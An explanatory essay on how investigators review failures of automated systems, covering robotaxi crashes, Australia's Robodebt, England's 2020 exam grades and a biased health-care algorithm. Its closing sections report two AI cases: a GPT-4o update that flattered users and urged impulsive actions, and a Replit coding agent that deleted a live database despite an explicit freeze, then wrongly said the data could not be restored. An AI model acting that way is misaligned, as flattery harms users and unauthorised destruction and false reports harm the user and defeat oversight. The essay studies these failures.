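Carrier Management (2024), citing Exponent's analysis, reports that a side camera showed the woman's legs, and that the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent compared the car with an alert and attentive human driver, who would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The evidence therefore supports a finding that the system had information about its real situation but did not recognise it.

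Exponent's imagined driver only has to know that the car has hit something and that it is unsafe to move before finding out what, not that someone is under the car. This suggests a second possible fault, in the pullover rule. Cruise wrote that the car had determined the collision to be "a side impact with the pedestrian". If the software had registered that it hit a person, and its design still allowed it to drive on, the rule was wrong. A better impact detector would have helped this woman, but perhaps not someone whom a car really did hit from the side and then trapped. Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November 2023, but didn't explain in its summary whether the new software has to locate a person it has hit before the car moves.

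The published evidence on the Cruise crash is weaker than the NTSB's in Tempe. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for the study of law and the internet, notes that Cruise released only a heavily redacted version of Exponent's analysis and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Cruise also commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors. The lawyers explicitly left judgments about the cars' safety to people with engineering expertise.

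The lawyers who reviewed the crash examined what people at Cruise knew and whom they told. They interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, according to the review, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a woman. Staff who briefed officials that day planned to show a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

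The lawyers found no proof of intent to deceive. They concluded that Cruise's leaders had fixated on correcting media reports that blamed the accident on their car rather than the other driver's. Cruise was right about the first impact, but this fixation drew attention away from what its car did afterwards. An incident review can make the same mistake if it stops after establishing who started the sequence of events.

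### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers who meet a school bus displaying its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly failed to do so. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an evaluation in October 2025, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta the month before (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Texas officials then reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

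The passes continued, and NTSB had opened its own investigation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), NTSB's preliminary report, describes one of them. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An unoccupied Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.

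The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who can advise the car from a distance. A fourth human driver passed the bus. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The software evidently had a rule about school buses and their signals, since it would otherwise be hard to explain why the car stopped and asked that question. The error was in applying the rule on the road. The law depended on whether the signals were active, and neither the software nor the agent established this correctly. The evidence so far suggests that the system, which includes the agent as well as the car, failed to recognise the relevant information.

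This finding is provisional because NTSB has not published what the agent could see. If the agent had a blurred or badly timed picture, the agent's part in the failure would be a lack of information. The finding about the car might also change. Its cameras faced a bus with extended stop arms, and investigators may find that the software detected the arms but that its designers allowed the agent's answer to override the detection. In that case, the car would have recognised the information but not acted on it.

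Two days after NTSB released these facts, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). NTSB had not determined this, and its preliminary report described the probable cause as still under investigation. Someone who read only the headline would blame the agent, just as someone who read the Tempe report quickly would blame the operator. The headline leaves out why Waymo's designers let a single "No" release the car, and whether anything in the software could have checked that answer.

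The January incident also shows how a software update can miss part of a problem. It can change when a car stops or what it asks, but it will not necessarily stop a person in Michigan from giving the wrong answer. NTSB's investigation also covers a car passing a bus on a special-needs route two days later. NTSB later added an incident from 25 March, as reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Public accounts do not establish whether the cars in the other incidents missed the signals, misjudged what the law required or also received bad advice. The safety engineer Philip Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and he expected NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

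### Comparing the system with a competent human driver

Investigators in both Tempe and San Francisco asked what a competent person would have done. The comparison is useful because it reveals expectations that nobody wrote down. Cruise's engineers may never have written "do not move until you know what you have hit", but few drivers would need to be told this. Exponent's one sentence about an attentive driver makes the gap obvious.

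The answer depends heavily on which human driver the reviewer compares the system with. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same school bus illegally. The Waymo car did rather well compared with them, because it stopped and asked, but a competent driver would have stayed stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief as confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. He could be right even if the cars fail to apply a rule that every licensed driver is supposed to know. Comparing accident rates can help a city decide whether to allow the cars on its roads, but it doesn't show a reviewer what the system failed to recognise.

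For the Tempe crash, NTSB calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph at full braking, so a driver who saw the woman when the sensors detected her would have had 3.5 seconds. But the car was still on a curve at that point, and drivers on a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. Counting from where the road straightened, NTSB allowed 1.9 seconds. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would "likely" have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

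The human-factors site Visual Expert agrees with almost everything in NTSB's report but argues that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision. This seems plausible at the low end of NTSB's range, where the driver would have had about two seconds to notice a figure in dark clothing at night, understand that she was crossing and brake as hard as the car allowed.

The operator's job also differed from an ordinary driver's. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and NTSB writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. It calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency. A fair comparison would therefore be with other people watching a car that nearly always drives itself. That comparison makes Uber's reliance on a single operator look much worse, though it would not excuse her streaming a television show.

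Reviewers also have to decide when to start comparing the car with a careful driver. Cruise said its car "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. That may be true once the other vehicle threw her, but she had been crossing against the signal and had stopped among moving traffic, and the car had been tracking her. A reviewer could reasonably ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing her there.

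Koopman argues this point in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* using a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, causing a minor injury. The car was within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A competent driver treats these facts as reasons to slow down before any child steps out.

A simulation's starting point can hide this kind of context completely. In some of its simulations, Waymo compares its software with a model driver who is always attentive, a standard no real person meets. But the model driver starts from the situation the Waymo car was already in when the conflict began, including its speed. The test can therefore show whether the car reacted as fast as an ideal driver, but not whether an ideal driver would have been going more slowly past the school.

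### Where hindsight distorts the comparison

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how foreseeable it was. A reviewer who asks what a competent driver would have noticed is especially exposed to it, because the reviewer already knows where the pedestrian was.

Tempe police tested visibility by having an officer drive the Uber car towards another officer, who held a bicycle and stood in for the pedestrian. The driver saw the stand-in from 637 feet. The car was moving at only 5 mph, and the test was meant to find when a pedestrian would come into view. The result therefore shows that the streetlights were adequate, but it is weak evidence of when an ordinary driver at 45 mph would have noticed the pedestrian. NTSB's allowance for the curve is a good correction because it is based on where drivers normally look.

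In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". This is a strong criticism of Uber but a weak one of anybody on the road, because a driver needs to know which evening someone will cross in front of the car, and a company planning thousands of night-time trips through a city does not. Records covering ten years listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on the stretch of road where the crash happened.

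The hindsight objection does not apply to the criticism of Uber, which rests on evidence from before the crash: the training with dummies, the operators' encounters with jaywalkers and the 18 phone violations. It is harder to assess Landsberg's remark that "in hindsight" Volvo's own system was better able to detect the pedestrian. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

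Uber ran a similar test on its revised software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This was to be expected, because Uber's engineers had changed the software after studying this crash. The result shows that they repaired the faults they found, but not how the software would treat a person in a wheelchair or someone pushing a shopping trolley. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms once it removed the braking pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

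Logs from nights without a crash would have been a better test of what Uber could have known. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and reviewers could have searched those trips for other pedestrians whom the software had repeatedly reclassified without anyone being hurt. They could also have counted how often the pause had prevented an unnecessary emergency stop, which Uber said was its purpose.

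## Inquiries and audits of systems that decide about people

When software that decides about welfare payments, exam grades or medical care causes harm, the harm is spread across thousands of letters and scores that each look ordinary. Years can pass before anyone notices a pattern. Reviewers then have to work from files, testimony and statistics, whereas a crash investigator can start from a damaged car and its logs.

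Australia's Robodebt scheme, the model that graded England's pupils in 2020 and an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care all did roughly what their makers had specified, yet failed the people they were meant to serve. A royal commission investigated Robodebt, a statistics regulator reviewed the grading model, and a team of academics audited the American algorithm. These reviewers differed widely in their powers and in what they could find out about anyone's goals.

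### How Robodebt turned a yearly total into a debt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a largely automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people had received in error. In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. *Report* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints the overview in which the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, explains how the scheme worked.

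Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight, because the payment is meant to support people when they need it. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight should get help then, whatever they earned earlier in the year.

Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits. Employers reported wages to the tax office and did not have to specify a period shorter than the financial year. DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years. When the figures differed, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

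Robodebt's designers planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online and with as few staff as possible. The process had four steps:

1. Software compared the employer's total with the recipient's declared earnings.
2. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the recipient and told them to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review.
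4. If the averaged income in any fortnight was above the amount at which benefits start to fall, the software treated the person as overpaid. DHS then demanded the money back, and could add a 10% penalty.

The third step affected people who did exactly what the letter asked. Some logged on and correctly confirmed their employer's name and total pay, but were not warned that DHS would use their answer to calculate a debt.

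In an invented and simplified case, a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully declaring no income. Her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the full year.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
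| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit each fortnight | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

The woman owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty.

Now suppose a man earns $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for 13 of them and declares no earnings. He does owe $5,850. The tax office holds the same total for both people, so no calculation based on the total alone can tell them apart. The total is a good reason to ask questions, and DHS used it that way before Robodebt, but it can't prove a debt.

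The main finding is that Robodebt had the wrong objective, because its designers built it to raise debts on evidence that could not establish them. They treated the employer's total as the primary evidence and required recipients to disprove it, sometimes for work done five years earlier. DHS had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. A reviewer might record a finding of missing information, since the software had no verified earnings for each fortnight, but DHS did hold the woman's own declarations, which were correct.

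Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, points to a second bad assumption, that people who did not reply had accepted the debt. Many had moved house or stopped checking an old online account. By late January 2017, according to DHS's figures, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

### Warnings that officials already had

According to the Commission's chronology, which the Attorney-General's Department condenses in its *Summary of the report*, officials had evidence against averaging before the scheme began and received more almost every year until it ended.

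| When | Evidence | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. | DHS went on developing the proposal. |
| 2014 | DHS compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand. Just over 95% differed. | DHS went on developing the proposal. |
| Early 2015 | DSS said that the plan required a change in the law. | Officials removed the references to averaging from the Cabinet proposal, which assured ministers that the way DHS assessed income would not change. |
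| May to June 2015 | DHS ran a pilot with 2,600 recipients. About 60% did not respond. | Staff drafted a brief for the head of DHS, but a manager stopped it. |
| March 2017 | A tribunal concluded that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. | DHS did not appeal, and continued averaging. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised DSS, in draft, that averaging was not permissible. | DSS never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. |
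| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. | In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. |

The 95% figure shows that the method rarely gave the right answer, and DHS knew this before Cabinet approved the plan. It doesn't show that DHS would overcharge 95% of people, because a difference could have been small or in the recipient's favour. The pilot then showed how often DHS would have to use the method. The Commission concluded that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts from its report published by Self Employed Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

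The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an independent inquiry in early 2017, while the scheme was running, and asked whether averaging was lawful. DSS gave him new legal advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" and withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent it but falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process. The Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. His review failed largely because he relied on the departments he was investigating to choose his evidence.

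The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It did this for every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who may have owed something. Nobody has established how many of the 381,000 owed nothing.

### Whose goal a reviewer should use

The government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. If saving money was the goal, the software served it well for a while, because it could raise debts far faster than staff could.

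Holmes had good reason to reject that standard, because Parliament had set the benefit's purpose in law and neither ministers nor officials could replace it with a savings target. She wrote that averaging treated people as though they had earned money when they had not, and so undermined the reason for a safety net.

Peter Whiteford, a social-policy professor who analysed DSS's data for the Commission, reached a similar conclusion from the history of the policy. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, he says that averaging is completely inconsistent with the policies governments had developed since the 1980s. Reviewers of a company's refund software would rarely have such clear evidence of its purpose, and would have to work it out from contracts, design documents and interviews.

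### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 ministers closed Britain's schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled the summer exams. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, and its counterparts in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had to produce grades without exams. The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed how all four did this in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021).

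The models combined teachers' grade predictions, their rankings of pupils in each subject, and past results, including those of earlier pupils at the same school. Each model had to give every pupil a single grade in each course, keep national standards steady and avoid disadvantaging any group.

These aims can conflict even when everyone is honest. In a hypothetical school, teachers predict an A for five of their 20 chemistry pupils, although about three in 20 have earned one in past years. In a normal year, a couple of those five might do worse than predicted in the exam, so three may be an excellent forecast for the school, but nobody can know which two would have missed an A. A model that follows the teachers' ranking gives an A to the top three and a B to the other two, so the pupil in fourth place loses her A without having made a mistake.

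A school's past results can also lower the grade of its best pupil. If nobody at the school has earned the top grade in chemistry in recent years, the model is unlikely to award it to a pupil this year, however good she is. The model's inputs include her teachers' view of her, but no exam paper that could overrule the school's record.

When the results came out in August 2020, the public reaction was so hostile that all four countries reissued grades based on those that schools had submitted. This respected teachers' judgements of individual pupils but sacrificed consistency with earlier years' grades. Ministers had wanted both, but the model could not achieve both with the information available.

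### How the regulator judged public expectations

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) met the exam regulators, read published documents and assessed what the regulators had done against its code of practice, which covers trustworthiness, quality and value to the public. This allowed it to examine how carefully the regulators had tried to learn what people expected. It did not survey pupils, so it had less direct evidence of the expectations themselves.

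The exam regulators had consulted widely and made explanatory videos. But where they tested whether the public would accept the approach, they asked mainly about how grades would be calculated, not how the method would affect individuals. A parent may agree that a school's past results should count but still object when those results lower her son's grade.

Ofqual and the others made a similar choice when they checked the output. They analysed groups and found that gaps in attainment had not widened, but people reviewed few individual grades before results day. They expected appeals to correct any mistakes, but decisions about young people's futures depended on the grades as soon as they came out, so even a successful appeal could come late.

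According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, much of the anger came from a perception that the models had disadvantaged poorer pupils. The group analyses don't fully refute this complaint. A model can reproduce an existing gap without widening it, and a pupil who expected a grade for her own work can still object to being graded on other pupils' results.

The OSR called concern about large gaps between teachers' predictions and final grades "predictable", but it was writing after the protests, so this could be hindsight. Its criticism about openness has better evidence. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help and had told a parliamentary committee that the choice of model would involve difficult trade-offs, which Ofqual should explain. Before the results came out, the committee also called for more transparency.

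The Society and Ofqual later argued about why the help never came. According to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*, the Society claimed that a confidentiality agreement would have stopped its members from commenting on the chosen model. Ofqual replied that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within its advisory group.

In *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020), the OSR excluded individual students' results and the policy decision about how to award grades without exams. It also declined to say whether any exam regulator had performed well or badly. It could establish that the regulators had not properly tested the impact on individuals, but not whether ministers should have put fairness to individual pupils ahead of keeping national grades steady.

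Even so, the four countries used different models and all lost public confidence, which suggests that the task was a bigger problem than any one design. The OSR advises officials who commission models that a model may not be the best way to meet their need. Under the four findings, this case combines a wrong objective with missing information, since nobody sat the exams and better software could not have supplied the papers.

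### Auditing a proxy against the intended goal

The care algorithm that Walsh and Schulker analysed became widely known because of an earlier statistical audit, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The audit compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The data included each patient's risk score from the algorithm, later medical costs and detailed health information.

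They first checked the algorithm against its stated objective of predicting costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm did what its developers had trained it to do.

They then compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also indicated that the Black patients were sicker.

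In symbols, let s be the risk score, C the patient's later cost and H the burden of illness. E means the average among patients with a given score:

- E(C | s, Black) ≈ E(C | s, white)
- E(H | s, Black) > E(H | s, white)

Both can be true because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. The developers had deliberately left race out of the inputs, but this did not help because the disparity was already in the costs they had set the algorithm to predict.

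To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, although a hospital couldn't use the simulation directly as a new algorithm.

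Their next test is more useful to a reviewer looking for a cause. They trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Because the inputs and the method stayed the same, the change in target explains the difference. This is strong evidence that the algorithm had the wrong objective.

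The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. These tests measured only who would get a high score, so they did not establish whether anyone became healthier.

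The new target also has weaknesses. A chronic condition appears in a patient's record only if a doctor diagnoses it, so people who have trouble seeing a doctor may look healthier than they are. If this happens more often to Black patients, the audit understates the disparity. The programme arguably should have been trying to predict which patients extra care would help most, and those are not necessarily the patients with the most illnesses.

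The audit describes one product at one hospital more than a decade ago, so it does not measure hospital software today. Within days of the audit's publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to demand an explanation.

In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that bars hospitals it funds from discriminating through tools that support care decisions. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use attributes such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Such a search might flag the care algorithm for using age and sex. But a hospital that looked only at the inputs could easily miss the racial disparity, which came from what the algorithm was built to predict.

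Reviewers can use the same method on other systems. They need to write down the intended goal, find a measure of it that is independent of the system's target, and use it to compare people who received the same score or decision. If the comparison reveals a gap, they can change the target and run the system again.

DHS made the central comparison for Robodebt in 2014, when it checked averaged debts against debts calculated by hand. The hand calculations were a good measure of the intended goal and the result was clear, but DHS still went ahead with the scheme. No such comparison was possible for the 2020 grades, because nobody knows what those pupils would have scored in an exam.

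### What an inquiry and an audit can each establish about goals

Obermeyer and colleagues could not prove from their statistics what the hospital had wanted. They inferred the goal from the stated aims of such programmes. If the hospital's managers had privately wanted only to reduce spending, predicted cost would have been much closer to their real goal, and the same numbers would show that the hospital had misdescribed the programme to patients. A reviewer needs emails, minutes and testimony to tell whether a poor proxy was a mistake or a deliberate choice.

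The Robodebt Royal Commission had the power to demand information and documents. It issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. By comparing successive drafts of the Cabinet proposal, it could see that the word "averaging" disappeared after the Department of Social Services' lawyers objected, which data about the debts would not have shown.

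Even with these powers, it is hard to establish what an individual knew or intended. Holmes referred six people to Australia's new anti-corruption agency, the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), describes how investigators examined the thousands of documents she supplied and questioned more than 40 witnesses. They concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading DSS officials in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017.

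The agency cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including an official who, according to Holmes, had knowingly taken part in conduct that misled the Ombudsman. The two conclusions don't necessarily conflict, since corrupt conduct has its own legal definition. Still, a reviewer should be cautious about treating one inquiry's account of someone's motives as settled, even when many documents support it.

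The National Anti-Corruption Commission also faced a conflict between learning what happened and punishing people for it. The two officials had made key admissions that helped investigators but were inadmissible in a criminal court. The remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, so the Commission did not refer the officials for prosecution.

Unlike testimony, an audit can measure harm that nobody involved has noticed. A doctor at the hospital saw one patient at a time and had no reason to know that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same scores. If interviewed, every engineer and administrator might have sincerely said that the algorithm ignored race. An audit can also begin before anyone complains, whereas the Royal Commission reported eight years after Cabinet approved Robodebt.

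An inquiry can also commission an audit. Besides Whiteford's analysis, the Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) published work by the consultancy Deloitte that traced how data passed between the tax office and DHS and how DHS used it to raise debts. Academics who start with an audit, however, can't summon a manager to explain the results. For a serious failure, reviewers should therefore try to get both kinds of evidence, using documents and witnesses to establish the goal and statistics to test whether the system served it.

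### Were these just human policy failures?

People chose every objective described above, so asking whether the software understood anything can seem odd. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, attributes Robodebt's failure to people's poor judgement about what the machine could do, not to the machine itself. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system"; the calculation that caused the harm was a division.

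This correctly places responsibility with people, such as the officials who removed "averaging" from the Cabinet proposal. But "policy failure" is too broad a description to guide repairs, because the people and the software made up one system, and the designers had changed how it worked.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers supplied the context. An officer who saw that someone had worked for only half the year could ask the employer for payslips. DHS sometimes averaged incomes, but usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular. Robodebt's designers removed the officer from most cases and added no other source of that context. DHS also went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week.

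The scheme's history suggests that having a person approve each debt would not have been enough, although Sun thinks the Commission's main message was that there should have been a "human in the loop". An officer who must follow the wrong rule will still produce the wrong debt, though more slowly. From July 2015, a year before the online system started, DHS ran a version in which staff handled the reviews. They still used averages when recipients did not reply, and DHS's use of averaging rose dramatically. In 2017 the minister brought back a manual step before the software could average someone's income, yet the scheme continued for more than two years.

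The objection is weaker for the care algorithm. Nobody has shown that anyone at the hospital adopted a policy of giving Black patients less help, or knew that the algorithm was doing so. The harm came from a technical choice that looked neutral and from a pattern in the data that the algorithm's makers had not examined. A reviewer who looked only for a bad policy might have found none and ended the review.

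In the case of the exam grades, ministers decided to replace exams with calculated grades and to keep national standards steady, and the exam regulators built what ministers asked for. A technical review could show that these aims conflicted, but only ministers could decide which one to give up.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body audit such systems for fairness and usability. It also recommended that officials attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, document the assumptions behind expected savings and test new programmes with recipients in mind. Publishing the rules would probably have quickly exposed the problem with income averaging, since any welfare lawyer could have seen it. If the legal advice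 had been attached, Cabinet would have had it before the scheme began.

Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member who criticised averaging in 2018, accepts in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that changes of this kind protect individuals better, but argues that they do little about the structural reasons why governments build harmful systems. In a later lecture, *Australian Social Services Scandals*, Carney (2026) again contrasts good progress on individual grievances with inadequate reform of systemic harms. On his view, the next scheme could publish its algorithm and offer a clear route of appeal, yet still place the burden of proof on people who no longer have their payslips.

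## Reviews of AI models and agents based on their records and explanations

A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts and answer questions afterwards about what it did. Reviewers of a crashed car or a benefits calculation have no such explanations to consult. Because both kinds of text read like testimony, people can easily give them too much weight. When OpenAI reviewed a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, it relied on records of how it had trained and tested the model, not on the model's written reasoning or answers.

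### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In between, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first review, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer, called that review "relatively thin" but thought OpenAI's second review resembled a good postmortem of a service outage.

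The second review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains an update. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

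A small change in weighting can be enough to make a model give a flattering reply instead of a frank one, for example when a user plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. This example is invented, and OpenAI's review doesn't give the real weights.

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User feedback | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with feedback at 20% of the weight | 0.72 | 0.66 |
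| Total with feedback at 30% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.69 |

At 20% training favours the frank reply, and at 30% it favours the flattering one, although nobody has asked for flattery.

OpenAI described its goal for ChatGPT as helping people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. A user who asks about his savings may give a thumbs-up to a reply he loves and be much worse off a year later, so his approval is only a proxy for whether the reply helped him. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not treated as a primary focus.

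The evidence supports an unusually clear finding of wrong objective, because OpenAI had already written down the goal that its training failed to meet. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

### The warnings OpenAI discounted

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests on it and gave it to a small number of users, and both results looked good. However, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between these results and the testers' impressions, and it decided to launch the update.

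The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well. The care algorithm would also have passed if its makers had tested it only on predicting future costs.

None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, so it would be unfair to say they had identified the problem. Their remarks look much more pointed in hindsight. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, even though its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model.

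OpenAI is careful to say that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would have shown how much each change contributed. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible main cause, but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

Some of the fixes make sense whichever change caused the problem. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user trials look good.

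### The Replit agent's confession

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. After the deletion, the agent explained why it had deleted the database.

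When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had seen empty results from the database, panicked, and run a command without permission, in violation of his explicit instructions. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to when he tried.

Readers of Lemkin's screenshots could easily conclude that the agent knew about the freeze and ignored it, which would be a finding of information recognised but not acted on. The confession can't prove this, since at least two other explanations would fit it:

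- The software around the model may have dropped the freeze instruction before the deletion, as Huang says happened with the Meta researcher's email agent. Lemkin's angry questions would then have put the instruction back in front of the model in time for its confession. The finding would be information missing.
- The model may have had the instruction but failed to register that its command would affect live data. The finding would be information not recognised.

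Reviewers could test the first explanation with a log of the exact input the model received just before the deletion. The second is harder to test, but they could at least check whether anything in that input identified the database as live.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. This fix is sensible whatever the agent understood, because it limits what an agent can destroy. But it doesn't help reviewers decide why this agent ran the command, or whether the next one will respect a freeze on something else.

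### Why a confession is newly written text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text from the text so far. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the model received the conversation, which probably included its own commands and their results, followed by his question. It then produced a likely continuation of that text, with no record of its reasons to draw on.

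If a different model were given the same transcript, with the commands presented as its own, it could write an apology as fluent and a motive as plausible as the first model's, even though it never touched the database. Models learn from what people write, and people write things like "I panicked" after deleting something important.

Within one conversation, a model can draw on intermediate calculations from its earlier text, so its later explanation of an action may have some connection to what produced the action. But ordinary training doesn't check a model's explanations against those calculations, because the people doing the training usually can't read them.

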